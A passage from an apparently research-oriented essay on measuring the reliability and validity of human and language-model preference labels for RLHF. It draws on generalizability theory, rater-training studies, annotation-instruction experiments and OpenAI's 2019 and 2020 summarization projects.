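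Preference pairs avoid some of this difficulty, because a rater who dislikes everything dislikes both responses, and that general dislike cancels out in the comparison. Developers who instead ask raters to score single responses from 1 to 5, and keep only the responses above a cutoff, need the absolute coefficient.

The term $\nu_{pr,e}$ has two subscripts because it combines the raters' stable tastes with their one-off mistakes. When each rater scores a pair only once, the researcher sees only the sum of the two and can't separate them. Adding raters doesn't help, because each new rater adds another taste and another possible mistake.

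Retesting separates rater error from stable disagreement between raters about particular pairs. If raters judge the same pairs twice, without remembering their first answers, half the average squared difference between a rater's two scores estimates the error variance. If that estimate is 0.15 and $\sigma^2_{pr,e}$, which includes both sources of variance, is 0.25, the remaining 0.10 is stable disagreement.

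### One version of the instructions

Suppose a developer has calibrated its raters, asked them how strongly they prefer one response to the other, and somehow knows the true variance components. The numbers are invented:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.15 |
| Pair by version of the instructions | 0.25 |
| Pair by rater, after calibration | 0.05 |
| Residual | 0.20 |

The first row covers differences between pairs that persist whatever the instructions. The second covers preferences that change when the developer swaps one reasonable set of instructions for another, such as one that stresses thoroughness for one that stresses getting to the point. Each set includes its accompanying training. Pair-by-rater variance is small because raters have been trained through calibration to judge any given pair the same way. The residual contains slips and anything else the other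 rows leave out.

The developer uses five raters, one occasion and one version of the instructions. Averaging over five raters reduces the pair-by-rater and residual variance to (0.05 + 0.20)/5, or 0.05. How reliable the averages are then depends on what they are supposed to represent. If these particular instructions define the intended target, the version is a fixed facet and its 0.25 counts as signal:

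$$\frac{0.15+0.25}{0.15+0.25+0.05} = \frac{0.40}{0.45} = 0.89$$

If the target should hold across reasonable instructions, the version is a random facet and the same 0.25 counts as error:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.25+0.05} = \frac{0.15}{0.45} = 0.33$$

Both numbers are predictions the developer could test. If five new raters judged the same pairs under the same instructions, their averages should correlate with the old ones at about 0.89. If the new raters used a different reasonable version of the instructions, the correlation should be about 0.33.

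A developer who has used only one version of the instructions can't find this out. The data give a variance of 0.40 between pairs, but no way to separate it into 0.15 and 0.25. They would look the same if the instructions had no effect on preferences and the whole 0.40 belonged to the pairs. Adding raters would only make the developer more confident, because with thousands of them the first coefficient approaches 1 while the second can't exceed 0.375. The occasion poses the same problem, since a developer who collects all the labels in one week can't tell what raters would have preferred in another.

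Calibration can even push the two coefficients in opposite directions. Suppose that before calibration the raters had more varied tastes, and that the trainer then taught all of them one taste, which a trainer working from another version wouldn't have taught. Some of the disagreement between raters turns into disagreement between versions:

| | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
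| Pairs | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pair by version | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Pair by rater | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Residual | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coefficient for these instructions | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Coefficient across reasonable instructions | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The second column should please a developer with a written policy. But if the developer wants to know what people prefer, the data have become worse, even though every reliability figure available from a single version indicates an improvement.

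The second developer would do better to give each of the five raters a different version of the instructions. The coefficient across reasonable instructions would then be 0.15/(0.15 + 0.25/5 + 0.25/5), or 0.60, for the same five labels per pair. But scores from two raters would correlate at only 0.23, compared with 0.62 when they share a version, so anyone who judged the project by rater agreement would reject the better design.

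All this depends on what counts as a reasonable version. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, sets a strict rule. Different wordings must convey the same rubric, scale and descriptions, and a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. By that rule, "prefer the shorter of two correct responses" isn't an alternative wording of "choose the better response", and data collected with it have no bearing on the reliability of the original.

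The rule makes sense when the goal is to measure what the rubric describes. It is too narrow when a developer claims that the labels represent users' preferences. The developer chose the rubric, and other sensible people trying to find out what users prefer would have chosen different ones, so the universe of generalization for that claim has to include their rubrics too.

### Two G-studies with language models as raters

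Researchers have started to apply generalizability theory to language models that score writing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) reports a study in which 30 American college students of Mandarin each completed four writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which high-school students take for college credit. The students told a story from four pictures in two of the tasks and replied to an email in the other two. Two experienced exam raters and seven language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and one version of Claude, scored each of the 120 essays from 0 to 6.

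The variance components for the overall scores were as follows.

| | Human, stories | Human, emails | AI, stories | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Student by task | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

(The study also estimated how much tasks and raters differed in average score, which doesn't affect rankings.)

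In the human email scores, the student-by-task variance plays the part that instruction versions played in the invented example. If an examiner cares only about this one email, the variance counts as signal, and a single rater's scores have a reliability of (0.504 + 0.297)/0.943, or 0.85. If the examiner wants to know how well the student writes emails in general, it counts as error, and the figure drops to 0.53. Song and colleagues report both kinds of coefficient for a single rater and a single task:

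| | This task only | Tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Human, stories | 0.750 | 0.566 |
| Human, emails | 0.850 | 0.535 |
| AI, stories | 0.540 | 0.392 |
| AI, emails | 0.651 | 0.289 |

The email tasks do better in the first column, which is what people usually report as agreement between raters, and the stories do better in the second. An examiner who chose on agreement alone would pick the email tasks, which are a slightly weaker measure of a student's general ability than the stories when humans score them, and a much weaker one when language models do.

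The human raters were also more consistent than the models. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient for the combined score was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for language models. One human and two models together were more reliable than three models. For emails, however, adding a second model to one human and one model lowered reliability, because the models' scores then made up two-thirds of the average.

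The gap between humans and models should be interpreted cautiously. The two humans were AP exam raters who used the official scoring guidelines, so their consistency partly reflects calibration to the College Board's standard. The seven models, which included ChatGPT-3.5, varied widely in quality, and much stronger models have since replaced all of them. The human estimates are also rough because they come from two raters and 30 students.

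The study also has a hidden facet, the training document that gave the models the rubric and sample responses. The researchers wrote only one per task, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would change with a different document. If the documents varied in quality, some of the effect could be in the models' large student-by-task component. In a human exam, that component may reflect real differences in a student's performance across tasks, such as writing a good complaint but a poor invitation, rather than rater error.

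Kishore's tutorial focuses on the missing facet. In its example, three language models score 120 written requests from learners of English, each asking a professor for an extension. Every model scores every request five times under each of four wordings of the same rubric, for a total of 7,200 scores. Kishore generated all the data artificially, including the scores from three human raters, so the results are not evidence of how real models behave, but they show what the usual checks would miss if real models behaved like the simulated ones.

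Most researchers would check whether a model gives the same scores when they run it again. Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model and wording had a median of 0.93, which looks excellent. But the variance components show why it looked so good:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Request | 1.089 |
| Request by wording | 0.052 |
| Request by model | 0.154 |
| Request by wording by model | 0.072 |
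| Run-to-run variation and residual | 0.108 |

Repeated runs can reveal only the error in the last row. If the researcher wants scores that generalize to other wordings and models, the middle three rows also count as error, and the relative coefficient for one run is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. The absolute coefficient is lower, at 0.67, because its error term also includes differences in harshness between wordings and between models.

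The D-study shows how to allocate scoring calls. Running one configuration five times raises the relative coefficient from 0.74 to only 0.78. Four calls with four wordings of one model's instructions give 0.84, while four calls split between two wordings and two models give 0.88. Using all four wordings and all three models once each gives 0.93. If the researcher treats these three models as the whole instrument and makes no claim about others, the same scores give 0.98.

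Kishore had also built a bias into the data by making the models, but not the humans, reward length. The average over four wordings and three models correlated at 0.88 with the human average and had nearly the same mean, so it passed the usual tests of agreement with people. But for every extra 9.5 words, the models' score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score, on a scale from 0 to 5. The reliability coefficients didn't reveal this because every model favored length. Long requests therefore scored consistently higher than short ones, which added to the variance between requests, and the coefficients treat that variance as signal. Kishore found the bias only by checking whether the difference between model and human scores rose with length.

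That check requires human scores for comparison and someone who already suspects that length is biasing the scores. It would have missed a bias that the human raters shared with the models.

### Does training make raters more accurate?

Calibration usually raises agreement, but it may not bring raters closer to the truth. Many of the experiments that test whether it does come from psychologists who study performance appraisal, in which supervisors rate employees. They can film people doing a job well or badly, have experts score the film, and measure how close other raters come to the experts' scores.

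Early trainers focused on faults that showed up in the statistics. "Halo" meant that a rater gave the same employee similar scores on everything, and "leniency" meant giving nearly everyone high scores. Trainers explained these faults and told raters to avoid them. Raters often did, and many researchers assumed that this would make the ratings more accurate.

Bernardin and Pence tested this in a 1980 experiment, which Stamoulis describes in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (1990). They measured accuracy as the average distance between a rater's scores and target scores from a separate group. Raters who had taken the error training were less accurate than raters with no training. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training had taught raters a new response habit of giving lower scores and spreading them out more. This habit would make scores less accurate if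 most employees are good at most of the job, and they may well be, since companies try to hire good workers and bad ones tend to leave.

Trainers could easily make the same mistake with preference pairs. Suppose the longer response is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and a trainer worried about length bias tells raters that a fair rater would choose the longer one about half the time. Raters who follow this instruction have to mislabel at least 20 pairs. Their choices would look less biased toward length, and if they all mislabeled the same close pairs, they would also agree with one another.

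*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of 0.05 between measures of rater error, such as halo and leniency, and measures of accuracy. It recommends against treating halo and leniency as signs of inaccuracy.

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed a replacement, known as frame-of-reference training. Raters discuss what the job requires, then rate short descriptions of an outstanding, an average and an unsatisfactory worker and justify their ratings. The trainer tells them the correct ratings, explains them and discusses any differences. Bernardin and Buckley intended the training for raters with "idiosyncratic" standards, meaning ones that differed from the organization's norms, and openly wanted to replace the rater's standard with the employer's.

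Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, compared the older approach, error training, with a form of the newer one, accuracy training much like Bernardin and Buckley's. She randomly assigned 108 raters to one program, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate. Error training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy, and raters who took both programs did worse than those who took only accuracy training.

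Later reviews support her result. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four training strategies in a meta-analysis, and Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. They concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though more on some measures than others.

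The evidence is less clear about why the training works. Bernardin and Pence tried an early version in their 1980 experiment, with a lecture and discussion but no practice ratings, and those raters were no more accurate than untrained ones. Stamoulis expected raters with unusual standards to gain the most, as Bernardin and Buckley's account implies. Training did raise accuracy, but the expected difference between those raters and others didn't appear.

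*Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested the effects of training content and practice separately. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The training content raised agreement between raters but made them no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Someone who measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that the content improved the quality of the ratings.

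Training can also improve what raters notice without telling them how to value it. In observation training, raters learn to watch closely, take notes and remember what the employee did. According to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019), Woehr and Huffcutt found that this improved rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations and observation accuracy by 0.49, although few studies had tested it. The equivalent for preference pairs would be teaching raters to run code or check sources before choosing, which could help them whichever response they prefer.

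Any claim about accuracy depends on where the correct scores come from. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1977) measured students' accuracy against the average ratings of 14 experts. The main evidence for trusting those averages was that the experts agreed closely, with a median coefficient of 0.97.

Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond rating accuracy* that researchers define these "true scores" in different ways and that experts don't always agree on them. In their own studies, three graduate students with experience of such assessments watched the videos separately and then met to agree on scores. They gave one executive 4.0 out of 5 for analysis. An accuracy measure would count an undergraduate's score of 3 as a one-point error, even if the undergraduate had watched carefully and honestly thought the executive deserved it.

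The experiments show that raters can learn a standard in as little as 45 minutes and apply it to performances they haven't seen. If the standard is supposed to be users' preferences, the trainer would first have to ask users what they prefer, then train raters to predict their answers.

### Moss's argument and a reply

Most of the researchers discussed so far treat agreement as necessary, even if it isn't enough. Pamela Moss questioned this in a 1994 article, "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" She argued that requiring raters to work independently and agree, as is usual, pushes examiners toward standardized tasks with simple answers, and away from the varied, extended work that may best show what a student can do.

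Moss drew her alternative from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Readers who know the student's circumstances consider all of the work as a whole, propose interpretations, challenge one another and revise their views. Similarly, members of a university hiring committee read the applications with different expertise, argue about them and reach a decision without calculating the correlation between their first impressions. Their initial disagreement can be useful, because one member may have noticed something the others missed.

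Disagreement between preference raters can be useful. Suppose an experienced programmer and a beginner compare two answers to a coding question. The programmer rejects the first answer because it contains a security flaw, while the beginner rejects the second because it skips a step. Their labels conflict, but both faults are real. Calibrating the beginner to judge like the programmer would raise agreement but lose the information about the missing step.

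Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied to Moss that whether validity is possible without reliability depends on what reliability means. If it means only particular statistics, such as correlations between raters, validity is possible without it, because those statistics don't suit every problem. But validity does require reliability in the sense of evidence credible enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw. People who uncritically accept weak or unrepresentative evidence may still reach the right conclusion, but only by coincidence.

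Mislevy's reply seems right, and it is compatible with most of Moss's argument. A committee's decision can be credible without independent agreement if its members had the relevant knowledge, heard objections and recorded their reasons. But the Bradley-Terry loss leaves out those reasons. If the programmer and the beginner talk it over and choose the second answer, the reward model is trained only on that choice, without the information that the first answer had a security flaw or that the second skips a step. Anyone who has only the label also can't judge whether the discussion was good. The developer could, however, give the same pairs to a second committee of programmers and beginners and treat each committee as a single rater in a G-study, which would at least show how much the decisions depend on who is on the committee.

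## Experiments that changed only what raters were told or shown

The most direct way to measure how instructions affect labels is to give several groups of raters the same items and change only the instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) did this in a small hate speech experiment, reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They wanted to illustrate their distinction between descriptive and prescriptive instructions, which they had proposed because many datasets followed neither approach consistently.

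### What each kind of instruction is for

Descriptive instructions make labelling a survey of raters' beliefs, which suits a researcher who wants to know how people's views of hate speech differ. Prescriptive instructions suit a social media company that needs a model to apply its content policy consistently, whatever the raters think of the policy. Prescriptive instructions also put the standard in writing, so outsiders can read it and object. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice between the two open, because the labels then represent neither a range of beliefs nor one consistently applied belief.

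If two raters disagree under prescriptive instructions, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer should find out which. Under descriptive instructions, the raters may hold different views, so low agreement isn't necessarily a defect. Finding enough of the right raters is the harder problem. One descriptive project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 raters, but for only 15 texts.

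*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a similar distinction for preference data, between three possible roles for raters. In "extension", raters answer questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" on the developer's behalf, and the developer can freely overrule them. In "evidence", they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. In "authority", a representative group of raters decides how the assistant should behave.

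Coyne argues that agreement statistics suit extension and factual evidence, where raters should converge on a standard, but not cases where raters represent a population's preferences or decide on its behalf. That seems right, except when raters have to predict whether most people would find a response offensive. That question has a right answer even though people's opinions differ, so raters who disagree can't all be right.

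### The same posts under three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues took 200 Twitter posts from an older hate-speech dataset, choosing only posts on which the original three raters had split two to one. The majority had labelled half of these posts hateful and the other half not hateful. Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 raters in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same posts in the same order.

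The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and tried to ignore what other people might think. The prescriptive group judged whether each post met a linked set of detailed criteria for hate speech and tried to ignore their own feelings. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

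| Group | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Share of the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 | 83% |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 | 80% |

Detailed criteria raised agreement enormously, while the official-sounding question and short definition didn't raise it at all. (The control prompt also left out the request for objective judgments, so the criteria may not deserve all the credit.)

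Criteria can raise agreement by strengthening the original majority or by reversing it. Röttger and colleagues don't report how many majority labels differed between the groups, although they released the data needed to count them. Their statistics allow a rough estimate. The overall split between the two labels, shown in the last column of the table, can be calculated from percent agreement and kappa, which together determine the agreement expected by chance. The split was nearly the same in both groups, assuming that the same label was more common in each. But the descriptive group's disagreements were spread over many posts. If the share of raters choosing the rarer label followed a beta distribution across posts, that label would have won a majority on about 8% of posts in the descriptive group and 17% in the prescriptive group. The majority would then have changed on at least about 17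 of the 200 posts, and possibly on many more, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in these totals.

Even near-perfect agreement on labels doesn't show that raters applied the same criteria. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of raters use 12 guidelines to judge whether 200 news sentences were subjective or objective. The pair who labelled the sentences in the usual way reported that they relied more and more on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

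The other pair picked the guidelines that applied to each sentence instead of choosing a label, and the researchers converted their choices into labels. The two raters picked different guidelines in 115 cases, but in 66 of these their choices led to the same label, so anyone who saw only the labels would have counted them as agreement. This method took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences instead of 60, and results from two raters are rough. Still, a developer could use it on a sample to check whether raters are really basing their labels on a written policy.

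### What raters pick up from examples

Instructions usually include examples, and raters may learn more from them than the developer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets used to test language understanding. The raters wrote test items, mostly questions, and did not compare responses, so the results apply to preference pairs only by analogy.

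For each dataset, the researchers searched the examples in the instructions for repeated phrases of at least two words, merged phrases with similar meaning or wording, and called the most frequent one the "dominant pattern". In one part of MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, all three examples began with "how long did". They then searched the collected data for "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb.

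On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples followed the dominant pattern. This average counts each of MC-TACO's five parts separately, and each part had only two or three examples, all of which followed the pattern. Counting MC-TACO once lowers the average to about 65%. The items raters wrote followed the pattern 60.5% of the time. In Quoref, a reading test, 36% of the instruction examples asked for a name, compared with about 59% of the raters' questions.

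To check whether raters would have written many of these questions without seeing examples, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples, and ten responded. "How long" questions made up 68% of the total with examples and 38% without. Questions about names made up 32% with examples and 8% without. The task itself therefore explains some of the repetition, but the examples seem to have added a lot.

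The researchers also trained language models, now very dated, on only the questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models averaged an F1 of 55.9 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. The larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions narrowed the gaps to 4.0 and 1.4 points.

On DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, the model scored 44 points lower on questions outside the pattern than on questions that fit it. Once it trained on all the data, it scored 3 points higher on the questions outside it. So on DROP, at least, the gap came from the training data and not from those questions being harder.

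Something similar could happen in a preference project if the better response in every worked example by chance contained a bulleted list. Raters might start to favour lists, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. The model would also look accurate when the developer tested it on other pairs labelled by those raters, because the test labels would have the same bias.

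### Suggestions from a language model

Some developers have a language model suggest labels and ask people to check them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) registered their hypotheses and then tested the effect of this practice on 410 raters. The raters read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during COVID-19. They decided which of 20 labels applied to each quote, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five raters labelled almost every quote in each condition.

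One group saw no suggestions. Another saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text after the quote, a third saw the same text with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth found the suggestions already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers repeated the plain-text condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and again with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston.

Raters spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, raters reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident.

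Raters chose far more of GPT-4's labels when they saw them as suggestions. Without suggestions, a majority of raters chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. All five raters chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided and 38% when the form highlighted them. Raters who saw the plain-text suggestions found 19 quotes in which somebody based a vaccine decision on data, while unaided raters found four. A health department could draw quite different conclusions about why people got vaccinated, depending on which set of labels it used.

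GPT-4 also appeared to become much better at the task, although its labels had not changed. Its average F1 was 0.47 measured against the unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had read its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

The suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that unaided raters had missed. The experiment can't show whether they did, because it compares one group of hired raters with another. Community workers had written the list of themes and labelled quotes themselves, so their labels might have been a better standard for comparison.

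Agreement is normally evidence that a label is correct, because raters who work separately are unlikely to keep making the same mistake by chance. Raters who see the same suggestion can all repeat its mistake. Suppose raters answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time on their own, but when shown a suggestion, they copy it 80% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. On questions where the suggestion is wrong, two raters agree 76% of the time instead of 58%, and a majority of five raters is correct only 2% of the time instead of 84%. Most of the five labels are copies of the suggestion, so their agreement is little evidence that they are correct.

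Taking suggestions from several models may not solve the problem, because models can make the same mistakes. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's matched those of unaided raters. A safer approach would be to withhold suggestions on a random sample of items and measure how far the labels shift.

### The missing experiment on preference pairs

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have randomly assigned human raters to different instructions for the same pairs of AI responses and then trained a reward model on each set of labels. Developers change their instructions, as OpenAI did with the priorities it gave InstructGPT's raters, but it is hard to tell what effect such a change had without a randomized comparison.

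Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closest to isolating the effect of rater instructions, but they used a simple driving game instead of AI responses. Participants learned that a vehicle lost a point per move, gained one per coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers then randomly assigned nine people to each of three questions about pairs of paths. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices slightly but significantly toward the path with more points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. Reward functions learned from the answers to either alternative question still led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the preference question.

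In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten raters to add up the points along each path before choosing. The calibration succeeded, in that these raters' choices followed the rule more closely than an untrained group's, but the reward functions learned from their choices did worse. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in learning rewards from summed points. They could detect the worse result only because the game had a known scoring rule, and a question about necklaces has no such rule.

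In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on labels that human raters produced with and without guidelines and tools such as search engines. But the raters labelled different pairs in each condition, so the comparison can't show which preferences the guidelines reversed.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, kept the prompts the same but used a language model as the rater, and trained assistants on its labels without a separate reward model. The assistant averaged 41.5 points across five benchmarks when the rater had no guidelines, 41.3 when it had general ones, and 40.3 when it had detailed ones for each task and was also asked for explanations. *AIR* recommends simple prompts for the rater. That is reasonable advice for raising benchmark scores, but a developer with its own policy may want guidelines that don't improve those scores.

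A small but useful experiment on preference pairs could go as follows:

1. One hundred users write two prompts each and choose between two responses to each of their own prompts. This gives 200 test pairs with the user's own preference. The researchers prepare another 2,000 pairs for training.
2. The researchers write descriptive instructions, which ask which response the rater would rather receive, and a one-page prescriptive policy. The policy's authors label the 200 test pairs themselves.
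3. The researchers randomly assign 200 raters to four groups of 50, with two groups for each set of instructions. The two groups get different wordings of the same instructions, with no added criteria.
4. Each rater judges 40 test pairs and 40 training pairs in random order, then repeats eight of them a few days later. Every group thus provides ten labels per test pair and one per training pair.
5. The researchers train one reward model on each group's training labels, with the same starting model and settings.

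This takes 16,000 labels plus 1,600 repeats. Two thousand pairs is very few for a general-purpose reward model, but probably enough to learn a broad rule, such as preferring shorter responses.

The second group under each set of instructions gets the same instructions in different words, which shows how much labels vary when the meaning stays the same. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters preferred the same response again in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons, so some labels would change even with identical instructions. If 60% of possible raters favour a response, a group of ten will still favour the other one 17% of the time and tie 20% of the time. The researchers should therefore compare how often the majority reverses between groups with different instructions and between groups whose instructions differ only in wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeated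 items, rewordings and random order, among other checks, for preference data.

Researchers should report results for every rater they assigned to a group, including those who failed attention checks. Longer instructions may cause more raters to fail, and dropping those who fail would then leave different kinds of raters in each group.

The most informative result would be how well each reward model predicts the users' choices and the policy authors' labels. If the prescriptive groups agree more, and their reward models predict the authors' labels better but the users' choices no better, the policy would have led raters to apply its standard without making their labels reflect users' preferences more accurately. If the models also predict users' choices better, the policy has probably helped raters recognise what users want. With 200 test pairs, a difference in accuracy of less than about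 seven percentage points could easily be noise, so finding no difference would rule out only large effects.

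## OpenAI's summarization projects, 2019 and 2020

In 2019 OpenAI trained language models to write summaries that raters preferred, but its researchers didn't like the result. They tried again in 2020 with raters they had calibrated much more closely to their own judgments. The models, texts and training method also changed, so comparing the two projects can't isolate the effect of calibration as a randomized experiment could. But the researchers documented both projects in detail and were unusually open about whose judgment the labels were supposed to represent.

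### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, an early language model. Raters working through Scale AI, a labelling company, read a Reddit post or a news article and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers collected about 60,000 choices for each kind of text. Under the printed instructions, a summary was good if it was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and bad if it included information that wasn't in the text. The researchers write that they also told raters to penalize redundancy, though this isn't in the printed instructions. They did not tell raters to penalize copying.

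Before this training, the model copied about 4% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 8% of those in its news summaries directly from the source. Afterwards, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. By majority vote of three, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. They preferred lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source, to the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

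Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original model sometimes copied sentences, raters rewarded these because they were true, and training made the model copy more. Raters who cared about accuracy had good reason to choose the copies. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the figures were only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names.

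That doesn't explain why raters also preferred copies to human-written summaries, which the researchers thought were accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The other explanation is that raters had found a shortcut, since checking whether a summary is copied takes much less time than checking whether it is good. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

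Scale calibrated these freelance raters to a small group of trusted raters, not to the researchers. It taught the trusted raters the task, collected items on which several of them agreed, and mixed those items into the freelancers' work. It then removed freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers contributed only a small number of labels. If the trusted raters had picked up the shortcut, freelancers would have needed to follow it to keep working. There was also little time to catch problems, because the model was learning while the raters worked and their labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes.

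### Two versions of the agreement figures

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on 100 items for each of two tasks. One was summarizing Reddit posts, and the other was picking the happiest continuation of a passage from a story. With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The appendix gives these figures:

| | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
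| Two raters | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The body of the paper, however, gives researcher-rater agreement as 38% for continuations and 46% for summaries. The appendix gives those figures for agreement between two raters, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

If the appendix is right, raters judging summaries agreed with each other more than they agreed with the researchers, which is what a shared shortcut would produce. Chance-corrected agreement on summaries was 0.28 between raters, 0.17 between researchers and raters, and 0.48 between researchers. On continuations, where copying wasn't an issue, raters agreed slightly more with the researchers than with each other. The margins of error are wide, so the eight-point gap on summaries is only suggestive.

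### Were the raters wrong?

A year later, some of the same researchers found evidence that the 2019 raters' judgments of news summaries may have been reasonable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, report that their new, carefully calibrated raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human summary. On average, they rated the quality of the copied sentences 6.23 out of 7 and that of the human summaries 5.54. Adjusting for length reduced the copied sentences' score to 5.68, which was still slightly higher.

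The researchers suspected a mistake, so they looked at 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, the rater had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human summary. Thirteen of those 20 human summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were probably highlights from news websites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' scores were reasonable.

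The 2019 instructions were to mark down information that didn't appear in the article, so some raters who rejected human summaries of news were presumably following them. The researchers had also cut articles off after 500 tokens (a few hundred words), so anything a human summary took from further down would have looked made up.

The original diagnosis holds up better for Reddit, where the writer of each post also wrote its summary. In 2019 raters preferred the post's first three sentences to the writer's own summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly with their raters. Better human summaries may explain part of the change, since the 2020 researchers excluded very short ones, which they had found were usually bad. But it would take a lot of bad summaries to explain 97%, so the raters' standard probably changed too.

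### Calibrating raters to the researchers

The 2020 project defined its task as producing short summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments", so it was not trying to match Reddit users' preferences. The researchers hired raters because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms this is "extension", in which raters apply the developer's standard on its behalf.

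The procedure became stricter as the project went on, but it generally went like this:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, discussed their disagreements and drafted instructions.
2. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
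3. For each real comparison, raters first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, which helped expose ambiguous wording. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.
4. Most comparisons went to one rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to measure agreement and showed raters cases on which they had disagreed.
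5. The researchers occasionally labelled comparisons too and checked each rater against their own choices. They answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements over video. They kept good raters and fired the worst performers.

The researchers also checked whether raters' standards changed gradually over time. Most batches included comparisons between human summaries and those of one unchanging model. If raters had started choosing the model's summaries more often, their standards would probably have changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check wouldn't detect a standard that was wrong from the start, or a change that affected both kinds of summary equally.

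The instructions list six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities higher on the list generally count for more, but "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Raters would learn to make these trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website".

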